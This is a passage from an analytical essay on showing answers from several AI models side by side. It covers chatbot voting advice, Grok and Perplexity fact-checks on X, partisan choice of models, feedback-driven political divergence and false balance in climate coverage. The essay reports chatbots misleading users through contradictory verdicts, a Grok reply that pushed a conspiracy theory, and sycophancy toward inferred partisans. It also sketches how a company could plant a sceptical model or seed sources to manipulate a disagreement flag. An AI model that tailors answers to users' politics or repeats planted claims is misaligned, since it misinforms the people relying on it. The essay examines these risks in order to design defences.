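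Ten runs are enough to show some differences between the chatbots but not others. If both had the same chance of identifying Fidesz, a gap as large as five correct runs against ten would arise only about 3% of the time. When given the profile of Tisza, the main opposition party, ChatGPT never recommended the party and Gemini did so once, a difference that could easily be chance. Both chatbots clearly failed on this profile, which had a correct match. Asking again would have produced a different answer, but not the correct one. Both also discussed parties that were not standing, which suggests their information was out of date. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* notes that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, though Liberties does not claim that chatbots affected the result.

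Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Let *p*ₖ be the share of model A's answers that recommend party *k*, and *q*ₖ the share of model B's. One answer from each model will conflict with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ. Two answers from model A will conflict with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², and likewise for B. Subtracting the average of the two within-model rates from the between-model rate leaves:

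real difference = ½ Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

The Japanese rates show how much this matters. For simplicity, count only whether an answer names the JCP. On the constitution, GPT-5 Mini named it 73% of the time and Gemini 39%, so they would conflict on about 55% of attempts. But two answers from the same model would conflict on about 43% of attempts, averaged over the two models. Only 12 points of the disagreement come from a real difference between them. On China, GPT-5 Mini and Grok would conflict on 67% of attempts, of which 23 points are random variation and 44 are a real difference. (Some of the "random" part may come from the voters' invented backgrounds or from different search results on different days.)

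The Swedish and Swiss studies could not make this separation. Bruinsma and colleagues and Barmettler ran each prompt once with randomness set to zero, so each model gave its most likely answer. This is a fair way to compare models, but it hides the variation that users of ordinary chatbots would see. Changing the task can matter too. Across the 77 neutral requests about a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 balanced, and refused three times.

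A multi-model display could ask each model the same question several times and report the counts, for example "GPT-5 Mini named the JCP in 7 of 10 answers, Gemini in 4 of 10." This would cost more than asking once, but it would show the voter that neither model gives the same answer every time, which one answer from each cannot show.

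## Partisans choosing between Grok and Perplexity on X

In 2025, users of X could compare AI models in public. Anyone who doubted a post could reply and tag Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, or AskPerplexity, an account run by Perplexity, and the bot would answer in the same thread. Tagging both produced a rough multi-model display, but no synthesiser model explained why the replies differed.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

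People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. This looks like *motivated selection*, which means choosing a source or an answer because it suits one's political side, but the records don't include people's reasons for choosing a bot. Some Republicans may have used Grok because they liked Musk, and others because X promoted it.

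Grok often disappointed Republicans who hoped it would take their side. Both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Users from both parties also asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts. Grok may still have been more lenient than Perplexity, but it probably appealed to Republicans more for its reputation than for its verdicts.

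### How often the bots agreed

Renault and colleagues compared the bots with each other on posts that both had rated, and with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The bots contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts they both rated, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false. They differed more mildly on another 33.8%. If each contradicted claim was either true or false, one of the two verdicts on it was wrong. The bots' average error rate across all the posts they both rated was therefore at least 6.8%, before counting any errors they shared.

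Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of the posts, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 64.0%, so Grok was not necessarily wrong whenever it disagreed with them. Both bots fell significantly short of the human rate, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The versions of Grok that developers can build into their own software agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their rate was not significantly below the human one. The public bot's set-up may therefore explain some of its shortfall.

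The posts that both bots rated may also have been unusually contentious, since a user who disliked one verdict had a reason to ask for another. Some of the contradictions were probably random. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war. Many users had asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. The New Arab's *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict* reports that Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. A user who wanted a different verdict could get one by asking Grok again.

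### An error that both bots confirmed

During the same war, in June 2025, a false claim spread that China had sent military cargo planes to help Iran. The claim came from a misreading of flight-tracking data (Euronews, 2025). When users asked the two bots about it on X, both said it was true. Perplexity's bot cited "multiple credible reports", according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news.

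Some reputable outlets had published the false claim, and their reports led both bots to the same error even though the bots had rival owners and different audiences. A Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would both have been misinformed, and a careful user who asked both would have been more confident in the false claim because the bots agreed.

A larger panel might have helped. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on it, and six repeated it as fact. If a display had used three of these chatbots chosen at random, all three would have repeated the claim 12% of the time and exactly two 45% of the time, so a majority vote would have endorsed the false claim more often than not. But the three would have disagreed 82% of the time, so a disagreement flag would usually have appeared.

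Chatbots have since become better at this kind of question. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia in an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Grok's answers during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East were still mixed, according to *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026).

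When a bot makes a mistake, readers may see no correction beside it. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply, and that 84.4% of the 29,294 posts users asked it about never received a Community Note, a correction written by X's users. Grok refers to these notes in its fact-checks, as NPR (2025) reported, so a note and a Grok verdict are not always independent.

### Whether a display should name its models

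Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

One reason to leave model names off a multi-model display, at least at first, is that partisans may judge a column labeled "Grok" before reading it. The name is also a poor guide to what the column will contain, because a model's lean can apparently change faster than its reputation. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) presented Americans with anonymous answers from many models on 30 political issues. The participants judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models, according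 to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. By May 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that the usual answers of every model tested except Grok won more approval from liberals on average.

Users also have good reason to want the models' names. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. The New Arab reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification, and that Musk publicly rebuked Grok for citing Media Matters, a liberal watchdog he has sued. A voter could reasonably discount a model whose owner attacks its choice of sources. Without names, users can't learn which model has served them well or notice that two columns come from the same company.

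Brand names seem to make people more loyal to a model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use. Some saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels. Overall, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before. The published parameters imply rates of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. Random choice would produce only 25%, so people also had preferences that did not depend on names.

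One compromise is to reveal the models' names only after the reader has compared their answers. The reader would judge the text first and could still consider who owns each model. None of these experiments tested that order, and it would stop working if readers learned to recognise each model's style.

A policy of naming only politically neutral brands would be hard to maintain because partisans' views of a brand can change. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Perplexity's name did not divide participants in Renault and colleagues' experiment, but it could later.

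### Warnings that a model is biased

A display could also label each model's political lean. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested something close to this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT then tried to persuade the participant of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

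Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models can have biases that companies try to correct. Two other groups read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

| | No warning | Milder party warning | Stronger party warning |
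|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Persuasion lost | – | 23% | 28% |

The stronger warning also cut the share of participants who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general statement about bias did, so people were reacting to the suggestion that the model favoured their opponents. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, rather than ignoring the chatbot.

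This is only partly evidence of motivated reasoning in the usual sense of defending a conclusion one's party favours. The warnings had a similar effect whether or not the misconception matched the participant's party, and strong partisans did not react significantly more than others. People seem to have resisted a hostile source regardless of which conclusion it supported.

ChatGPT always argued for the economists' consensus, so if the economists are right, the lost persuasion mostly reflects people relying too little on correct answers. The experiment can't show whether a warning would protect people from a chatbot that was wrong. A label such as "leans Democratic" could put Republicans off correct and incorrect answers alike, as the general warning did in the invented example of a voter and a chatbot. Participants who saw the stronger warning still moved 72% as far toward the consensus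 as those who saw none.

### Choosing a source and choosing an answer

Motivated selection can happen when people choose which model to ask, before they see any answers, or afterwards, when they choose which answer to accept. The evidence is better for motivated selection of models.

In a second experiment from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 293 Americans chose one of two chatbots to check eight political headlines. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning news sites and the other searched right-leaning ones. Each had instructions to reflect its side's principles. Before choosing, participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot searched, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives.

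The choice had a limited effect on beliefs. Both chatbots had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and each labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true. In the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, a chatbot's perceived politics did not detectably change how much it lowered trust in false headlines. Perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that were politically unwelcome to the participant. The chatbot raised trust in these headlines less when the participant saw it as politically distant.

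Researchers at the University of Washington likewise found that both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the bias of whichever version of ChatGPT they used. Both results suggest that the other side's AI can also persuade people.

People followed the chatbots' mistakes too. In the first experiment, trust in a headline, measured on a five-point scale, fell by 0.78 when the chatbot correctly called it false and by 0.96 when the chatbot wrongly called it false. Trust rose by 0.45 when the chatbot wrongly called a false headline true. People who choose a congenial chatbot will therefore be misled more often if that chatbot is less accurate. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate in both experiments, but the gap could be much larger between chatbots that don't share a set of fact-checking sites.

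These effects are small compared with the 28% loss of persuasion that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, perhaps because participants were told different things. A list of news outlets lets people infer a chatbot's politics, while DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants that the chatbot was biased against their own party. The tasks also differed, and a verdict on an unfamiliar headline is easier to accept than an argument against something one already believes.

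Törnberg and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which the partisan gap in choosing real models was smaller. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one, which paid participants for accurate answers. The gap persisted despite the payment, which suggests that many people sincerely, though perhaps mistakenly, expected the model they preferred politically to be more accurate.

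*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* provides the clearest evidence against a simple version of motivated selection. Its 121 participants completed a questionnaire on their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

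When choosing which adviser to ask, participants picked the third one 40% of the time. They picked the one that matched both their favoured option and their reasons about 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the option about 29% of the time. This would be surprising if people mainly wanted an adviser to confirm their conclusion. But agreement mattered more to them when they considered giving the advisers a task. They also rejected all three advisers more often, in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf compared with 12% of choices about consulting one.

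The dilemmas had nothing to do with party politics, and the experimenters inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. People may welcome a challenge to their decision about an art residency but resent one to their views on abortion or immigration. If the result carries over to politics, a display could make an opposing answer easier to consider by relating it to the reader's own values. A campaign could use the same technique to make a bad argument more persuasive.

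None of these experiments had partisans read conflicting answers to a factual question and decide which to believe. Records from X could provide some evidence. If users were more likely to ask the second bot after the first gave an unwelcome answer, they were probably looking for one they liked better.

### Whether users could drive the models apart

Törnberg and colleagues consider how partisans' choices between chatbots might change the chatbots themselves. Companies train chatbots partly on users' feedback, such as which of two answers a user prefers. If Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots could become more politically distinct. They could then attract even more partisan audiences, whose feedback would push the chatbots further apart. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

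| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Politics influences which model people choose | An experiment with 1,884 people |
| Partisan feedback changes a model's answers | Training of real models on simulated feedback |
| People respond to the differences that feedback creates | Assumed, not directly tested |
| The steps reinforce one another over time | A computer simulation |

For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open-weight models. One model in each pair learned from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse mix. The simulated users preferred the answers most popular with their party in Pew surveys. Both models then answered 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ strongly.

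Across five training runs, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on an average of 40.9% of questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained by mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies also diverged on topics left out of the training, but the copies of the other two models did so less consistently.

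These figures don't estimate what is happening to commercial chatbots, because the models were small, the audiences were far more one-sided than those the choice experiment found, and the training was deliberately strong. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%. Törnberg and colleagues also didn't train pairs of models on the same mix of users for comparison, so some of the divergence may have been random.

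The third and fourth steps come together in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and then each model moves according to this rule:

new position = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

Here *z* is the model's current position, *f* is the average feedback from the users who chose it, *η* is how strongly it learns from them, and *λ* is how strongly its maker pulls it back towards neutral. The main simulation sets *η* at 0.05 and *λ* at 0.01. With a fixed audience, the model would stop moving at *ηf*/(*η* + *λ*), about 83% of the way from neutral to the audience's average. Raising *λ* to 0.05 would stop it at 50%. The spiral also requires the audience to change. A model that moves right must attract more right-leaning users, which raises *f* and moves the model further right.

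If Republicans choose Grok because of its owner or reputation, as the records from X suggest some may do, Grok's answers could drift towards its audience's views and then stop changing. The spiral would continue only if users noticed the changed answers and switched models because of them, which has not been tested.

The main simulation also uses a learning rate in the range implied by the stronger training and assumes users are about as sensitive to political fit as the choice experiment allows. Under other plausible assumptions, the initial differences between models shrink, so Törnberg and colleagues present the spiral as a possibility rather than a prediction.

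Models can come to differ politically without any such spiral. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (October 2026) described a study in which researchers pressed models to name a candidate in nearly 500 American races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, while OpenAI's model leaned toward Democrats. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its choices probably depended more on its online sources than on anything it had learned from users. Owners can also change a model deliberately. Of seven chatbots that Brookings tested, only Grok had shifted noticeably with politics in Washington.

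A single model can also answer partisans differently. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, link the political lean that researchers measure in a model to its tendency to adapt to whoever seems to be asking. In an exploratory test by Törnberg and colleagues, a version of Mistral trained to take account of users' parties gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19% to 24% of questions. If a multi-model display told every model the user's party, a Democrat and a Republican could ask about the same measure and each see answers that suited them from every model. Sending the models only the question, without the user's history, would reduce this risk.

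Companies could prevent the spiral by pooling feedback from users of all parties before training. In a small test with one training run per setting, paired models differed on 3.8% of questions with full pooling, down from 31.9%. But pooling within one company would do little if Republicans mostly used xAI's models and Democrats mostly used Anthropic's, so rival companies would have to share reference data or standards. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences the pool should represent.

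Pooling feedback creates another problem for multi-model displays, because models that learn from the same feedback may also learn the same mistakes. Partisan training would make the displayed answers differ more, but the differences would follow party lines and might not reveal errors any better. A display needs models that check facts independently. A company could encourage this by varying the models' sources and methods, without giving each party its own chatbot.

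## Climate news and the misleading display of two sides

Even a panel of models that check facts independently can mislead if the display makes a wrong answer as prominent as the right one. For years, newspapers covered climate change with this kind of *false balance*, presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favoured one.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured it in four leading American newspapers: the Wall Street Journal, Los Angeles Times, Washington Post and New York Times. These papers published 3,543 news articles on global warming between 1988 and 2002, and Boykoff and Boykoff read a sample of 636. Of these, 340 covered whether humans were contributing to the warming:

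| How the article treated human causes | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 53% |
| Gave both views but emphasised human causes | 35% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubt about human causes | 6% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 6% |

In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasised human causes of climate change. Balance became the norm from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Most reporters also lacked the time or expertise to check a scientific claim, so they quoted someone who disagreed with it. A company that shows two AI answers side by side and leaves the user to choose similarly presents a disagreement without checking which answer is right.

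Balanced climate coverage was easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, described a "discernible" human influence on the climate in its 1996 report, and its confidence grew after that.

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles about what to do about warming. They counted 78% as balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones, and treated this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that they mixed up what the science says with what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because scientists' agreement about the cause of warming doesn't settle the value-laden question of whether to make emission cuts mandatory. Of the two figures, only the 53% is evidence of false balance.

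### Manufactured doubt from tobacco to climate

Some companies had learned to take advantage of balanced reporting. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies faced growing evidence that smoking causes cancer. They hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and John Hill advised them to sell doubt about the findings, according to WWURA's *Merchants of Doubt*. The companies then promised to support health research and set up a committee for it, as Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers* recounts. The committee sent a booklet on the "cigarette controversy" to doctors, journalists and members of Congress, according to historical notes by the blogger Wink. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo quoted by Pomona College Magazine (2019).

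*Manufactured doubt* is uncertainty that someone creates or exaggerates to delay a conclusion or a policy. Oreskes and Conway (2011), in *Merchants of Doubt*, show that some of the same scientists disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. They had once been prominent researchers but did almost no original research on the issues they disputed. Oreskes and Conway think these scientists' main motive was political, because they saw regulation as a threat to free enterprise.

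In 1998, someone leaked a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, it proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists, training them in public relations and spending $600,000 on media relations. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. An article could therefore count as a success even if it concluded that the sceptics were probably wrong.

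### Whether coverage has changed

Most newspapers no longer cover the causes of climate change this way. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their sample included 2,662 relevant articles from 2005 to 2019:

| | Accurate | Falsely balanced | Contrarian |
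|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 newspapers | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| New York Times | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Washington Post | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph (Australia) | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| National Post (Canada) | 71% | 9% | 20% |

The fall from 53% to 6% somewhat overstates the change, because McAllister and colleagues' sample, unlike the earlier one, included editorials and letters and left out the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. But false balance was also rare in the two American papers that appear in both studies. In the National Post, contrarian articles outnumbered falsely balanced ones by about two to one, so its readers were more likely to see one-sided denial than a misleading debate.

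Television coverage has shifted in a similar way. The Conversation's *Multi-country media analysis shows scepticism of the basic science is dying out* describes a study of how 30 news programmes in five countries covered an IPCC report in 2021. On mainstream channels, doubts about the science were much rarer than in coverage of the previous reports, in 2013 and 2014. Some programmes included objections to climate policies. Science Feedback's *2025 review of climate misinformation and environmental coverage in the French media* counted 665 false or misleading claims on 18 French television and radio channels. Most of the recurring claims were about solutions to climate change. One was that renewable energy makes electricity prices soar.

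Disputes about policy are harder to display fairly than disputes about the cause of warming. People can reasonably disagree about whether to subsidise wind power, but an argument on either side may rest on a false figure. A display could present both positions and still correct the figure. Landgren, Osborne-Gowey and colleagues (2026), in *US television news coverage of climate change policy is aggregately balanced*, describe television coverage of climate policy as balanced overall but polarised, so people who watch only one channel may see little of that balance.

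### One comment from each side

An obvious remedy is to quote both sides and say how many experts are on each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw exactly what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and Koehler told them how the comments related to the panel's answers.

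One statement was that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed. The supporting commenter called this "as clear as economics gets", while the opposing one argued that a high enough tax was not feasible worldwide.

On the two statements that most economists supported, participants who read comments from both sides perceived less agreement among the economists than those who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the two statements that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

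The order of the comments affected the answers to one question. Participants rated the agreement as a better basis for policy when the supporting comment came first (3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the opposing comment did (2.87). The order of columns in a multi-model display might have a similar effect.

Koehler found the same pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants estimated a film's overall score from its numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read the most positive and most negative excerpts distinguished less clearly between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was modest in the first two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations, but rose to 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. It could be even larger in ordinary news, where a vivid quotation may attract more attention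 than a percentage.

People may fail to discount a comment that they know comes from a small minority. Or they may think of the experts as two camps and so judge expert opinion to be more evenly split than it is. Koehler's experiments don't show which explanation is right. Koehler also avoided climate change and other topics on which participants were likely to have strong opinions.

A synthesiser model could easily reproduce Koehler's format. It might write, "Four models say that humans are the main cause of recent warming. One says that natural cycles are." The count is accurate, but each side gets one sentence. Koehler suggests testing whether showing comments in proportion to expert opinion would reduce the distortion. Showing all five answers in full would come closer to proportional display than the summary does, though few people would read them all.

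### Telling readers what most experts think

A statement about the weight of evidence does help. Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments in which people read about climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read a mainstream view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. The estimates did not drop among participants who then read a statement about the broader consensus, and some of their perceptions and beliefs became more accurate.

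This is compatible with Koehler's result. All of Koehler's participants saw the percentages, so he measured how much the comments weakened the percentages' effect. Imundo and Rapp measured how much a statement about expert opinion helped people who had already read a contrarian view. A display can therefore benefit from such a statement, but the statement may work better without two opposing quotations beside it.

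*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested such a statement on a much larger scale, with 10,527 people recruited online. Participants first guessed, on average, that 85% of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change was happening. Some then read that the figure was 97%. Compared with a control message, this raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised their belief in climate change and its human causes by only 0.06 to 0.10 and had no clear effect on support for public action. The message corrected right-leaning participants' estimates slightly more than other participants' estimates, mainly because right-leaning participants had started further from the true figure.

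A second version added that 88% of climate experts considered climate change a crisis. This had no further effect on people's belief in a crisis, their worry or their support for action. The researchers suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade, because even a little dissent can weaken such a message. But participants had already guessed 84%, so they had little to correct. If the researchers are right, the problem would be worse for a small panel of models, because a single dissenter among five lowers the agreement from 100% to 80%, however strongly scientists agree.

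### How often a flag would mark a settled fact

Suppose each of five models is wrong on 5% of settled facts, and their errors are independent. All five would be right on 77.4% of these facts (0.95⁵). At least one would be wrong on the other 22.6%, so a flag shown whenever any model disagrees would appear on those facts.

Shared errors would lower this rate. The table compares independent models with models that make the same judgments on half the facts and judge the rest independently. It assumes each question has only two possible answers.

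| | Independent errors | Shared judgment on half of the facts | Shared judgment on all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model dissents | 22.6% | 11.3% | 0% |
| At least two models dissent from the majority | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| All five are wrong, so no flag appears | Almost 0% | 2.5% | 5% |

A low rate of flags on settled facts is therefore not always a good sign, because the models may be making the same mistakes. The rate would also depend on the questions. In Lenz's revised test, five models gave different labels on 63% of claims, but many of those claims were only partly true.

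A flag on a settled fact correctly indicates that the models disagree, but users may conclude that experts disagree too. Users would also find it hard to tell which flags mark real disputes. Suppose a user asks 80 questions about settled facts and 20 about real disputes, and every real dispute triggers a flag. If the models' errors are independent, about 18 settled facts would also trigger one, so almost half of the flags would be misleading. Requiring at least two models to dissent before a flag appears would cut the 18 to about two, but it would also miss some of the real disputes.

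### How an interested party could exploit the flag

The tobacco and climate campaigns are documented. A similar campaign against a disagreement flag is conjecture, but the flag would be an easy target. If any dissent triggers it, an oil company could set it off by getting just one model to output the claim that warming is natural.

The company could supply that model itself. It could train an open-weight model to dispute one finding, then persuade the display's maker that the panel needed a sceptical model. Where users choose the models, it could advertise its model to people who already doubt the finding. A flag triggered by any dissent would then appear on every question about that finding. If the flag required two dissenters, it would appear only when at least one of the other four models also erred. That would happen on 18.5% of settled facts (1 − 0.95⁴), about eight times as often as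 the flag would appear without the company's model.

Planting material in the sources the models use is the more plausible route, because parts of it are already documented. Both bots on X repeated the false story about Chinese cargo planes after reputable outlets had published it, and misinformation sites block AI crawlers much less often than reputable news sites do. Official pages can change too. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency edited its page on climate science to give more weight to natural causes. It is not known whether this has affected any chatbot's answers.

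A threshold gives little protection against seeding, because several models may read the same page. The flag would appear if two of the five repeated the page's claim, but if all five did, the user would see a false consensus with no flag.

The Nation (2025) quotes research by Melissa Aronczyk and Maxwell Boykoff, which found that politicians and influencers linked to disinformation try to portray fact-checking and content labels as censorship. A display that gave dissenting answers less space would probably face the same accusation.

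### When a lone dissenter deserves attention

*Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Boykoff and Boykoff were in effect arguing for censorship. The Boykoffs had objected to giving unequal evidence equal weight, which doesn't require silencing anyone. But hiding minority answers altogether could suppress dissent that later proves right. In the 1980s, few doctors believed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren when they said that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers. The two later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

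How often a lone dissenting model is right depends on how correlated the models' errors are. If all five models are independent and each is right 95% of the time, a model that disagrees with the other four will be right in only about one such split in 6,900. If four of them instead share every judgment and only the fifth is independent, the fifth will stand alone and be wrong on 4.75% of questions (0.95 × 0.05), and stand alone and be right on another 4.75% (0.05 × 0.95). The dissenter is then right in half of the splits, because the other four models amount to a single judgment.

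Real panels fall somewhere between these cases, so a maker can't assume that a lone dissenter is negligible. The maker also can't assume that an unusual model is valuable, since a planted one would be unusual too. The maker could use questions with known answers to test how often each model is right when it dissents alone.

Readers can also judge a dissenting answer partly by whether it cites original research on the question. Marshall and Warren had new evidence, while the professional sceptics in Oreskes and Conway's history mostly attacked other people's research. Citing original research is a useful clue but not proof, because an interested party can pay for research too.

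### Rules for displaying dissent

Suppose four of five models say that humans are the main cause of recent warming, and the fifth says that natural cycles are. A display could handle this in several ways:

| Rule | What the user sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any dissent | "AI models gave conflicting answers" | Makes a settled fact look disputed |
| Show proportions | "Four of five models say humans are the main cause" | Counts models instead of scientists |
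| Show reasons and sources | The fifth model's argument and the page it relies on | Takes time to read and check |
| Flag only two or more dissenters | No flag | Hides a lone dissenter that is right |

Showing the proportion of models on each side is better than only flagging disagreement, because users can at least see that the split is uneven. But Koehler's experiments suggest that a count won't fully offset the effect of quoting each side, and in Tokyo a single dissenter was enough to discourage people from following a correct majority.

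Showing reasons and sources gives users the best chance of spotting manufactured doubt. If the fifth model relies on a page from an oil company's lobby group, the display could name the group beside the answer, so users would see it without opening a link. But showing reasons could also make a weak position more persuasive if the argument is well written.

A threshold prevents most misleading flags when errors are independent. It could also apply to the size of a difference, so that estimates of $60 and $62 a year for a housing measure would not trigger a flag but estimates of $60 and $140 would. A threshold works poorly when several models share sources, and a maker who wanted to hide embarrassing disagreements could set it too high.

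For a settled fact, it is probably best to combine these rules and begin with the evidence. The display could open with "About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming", and put the fifth model's answer below it with its source. News organisations already do something similar. Physics Today's *New public editor at New York Times engages the false balance conundrum* quotes the editor as saying that the newspaper increasingly stated the evidence for human-caused warming in its own voice, without dismissing sceptics altogether. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes Imundo and Rapp as saying that a strong statement of the evidence can still leave room for fringe voices.

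This approach requires someone to decide which facts are settled. For climate change, the display's maker can use published scientific assessments and name them on the screen. A new ballot measure may have only one official cost estimate, or none. The display should then flag large differences between the models' estimates, even when only one model dissents, and show the assumptions behind each figure. Whether voters should accept the cost is a value-laden question, so giving both sides similar space would not be false balance.

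## Experiments with chatbots that say they are unsure

A chatbot can warn users about a weak answer without a second model, by adding a hedge or a confidence score. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for later experiments in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. All participants could search the web.

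Kim and colleagues compared four groups. The first saw only plain answers. The second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", on half. The fourth worked without the AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
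|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(The last group's "agreement" shows how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.)

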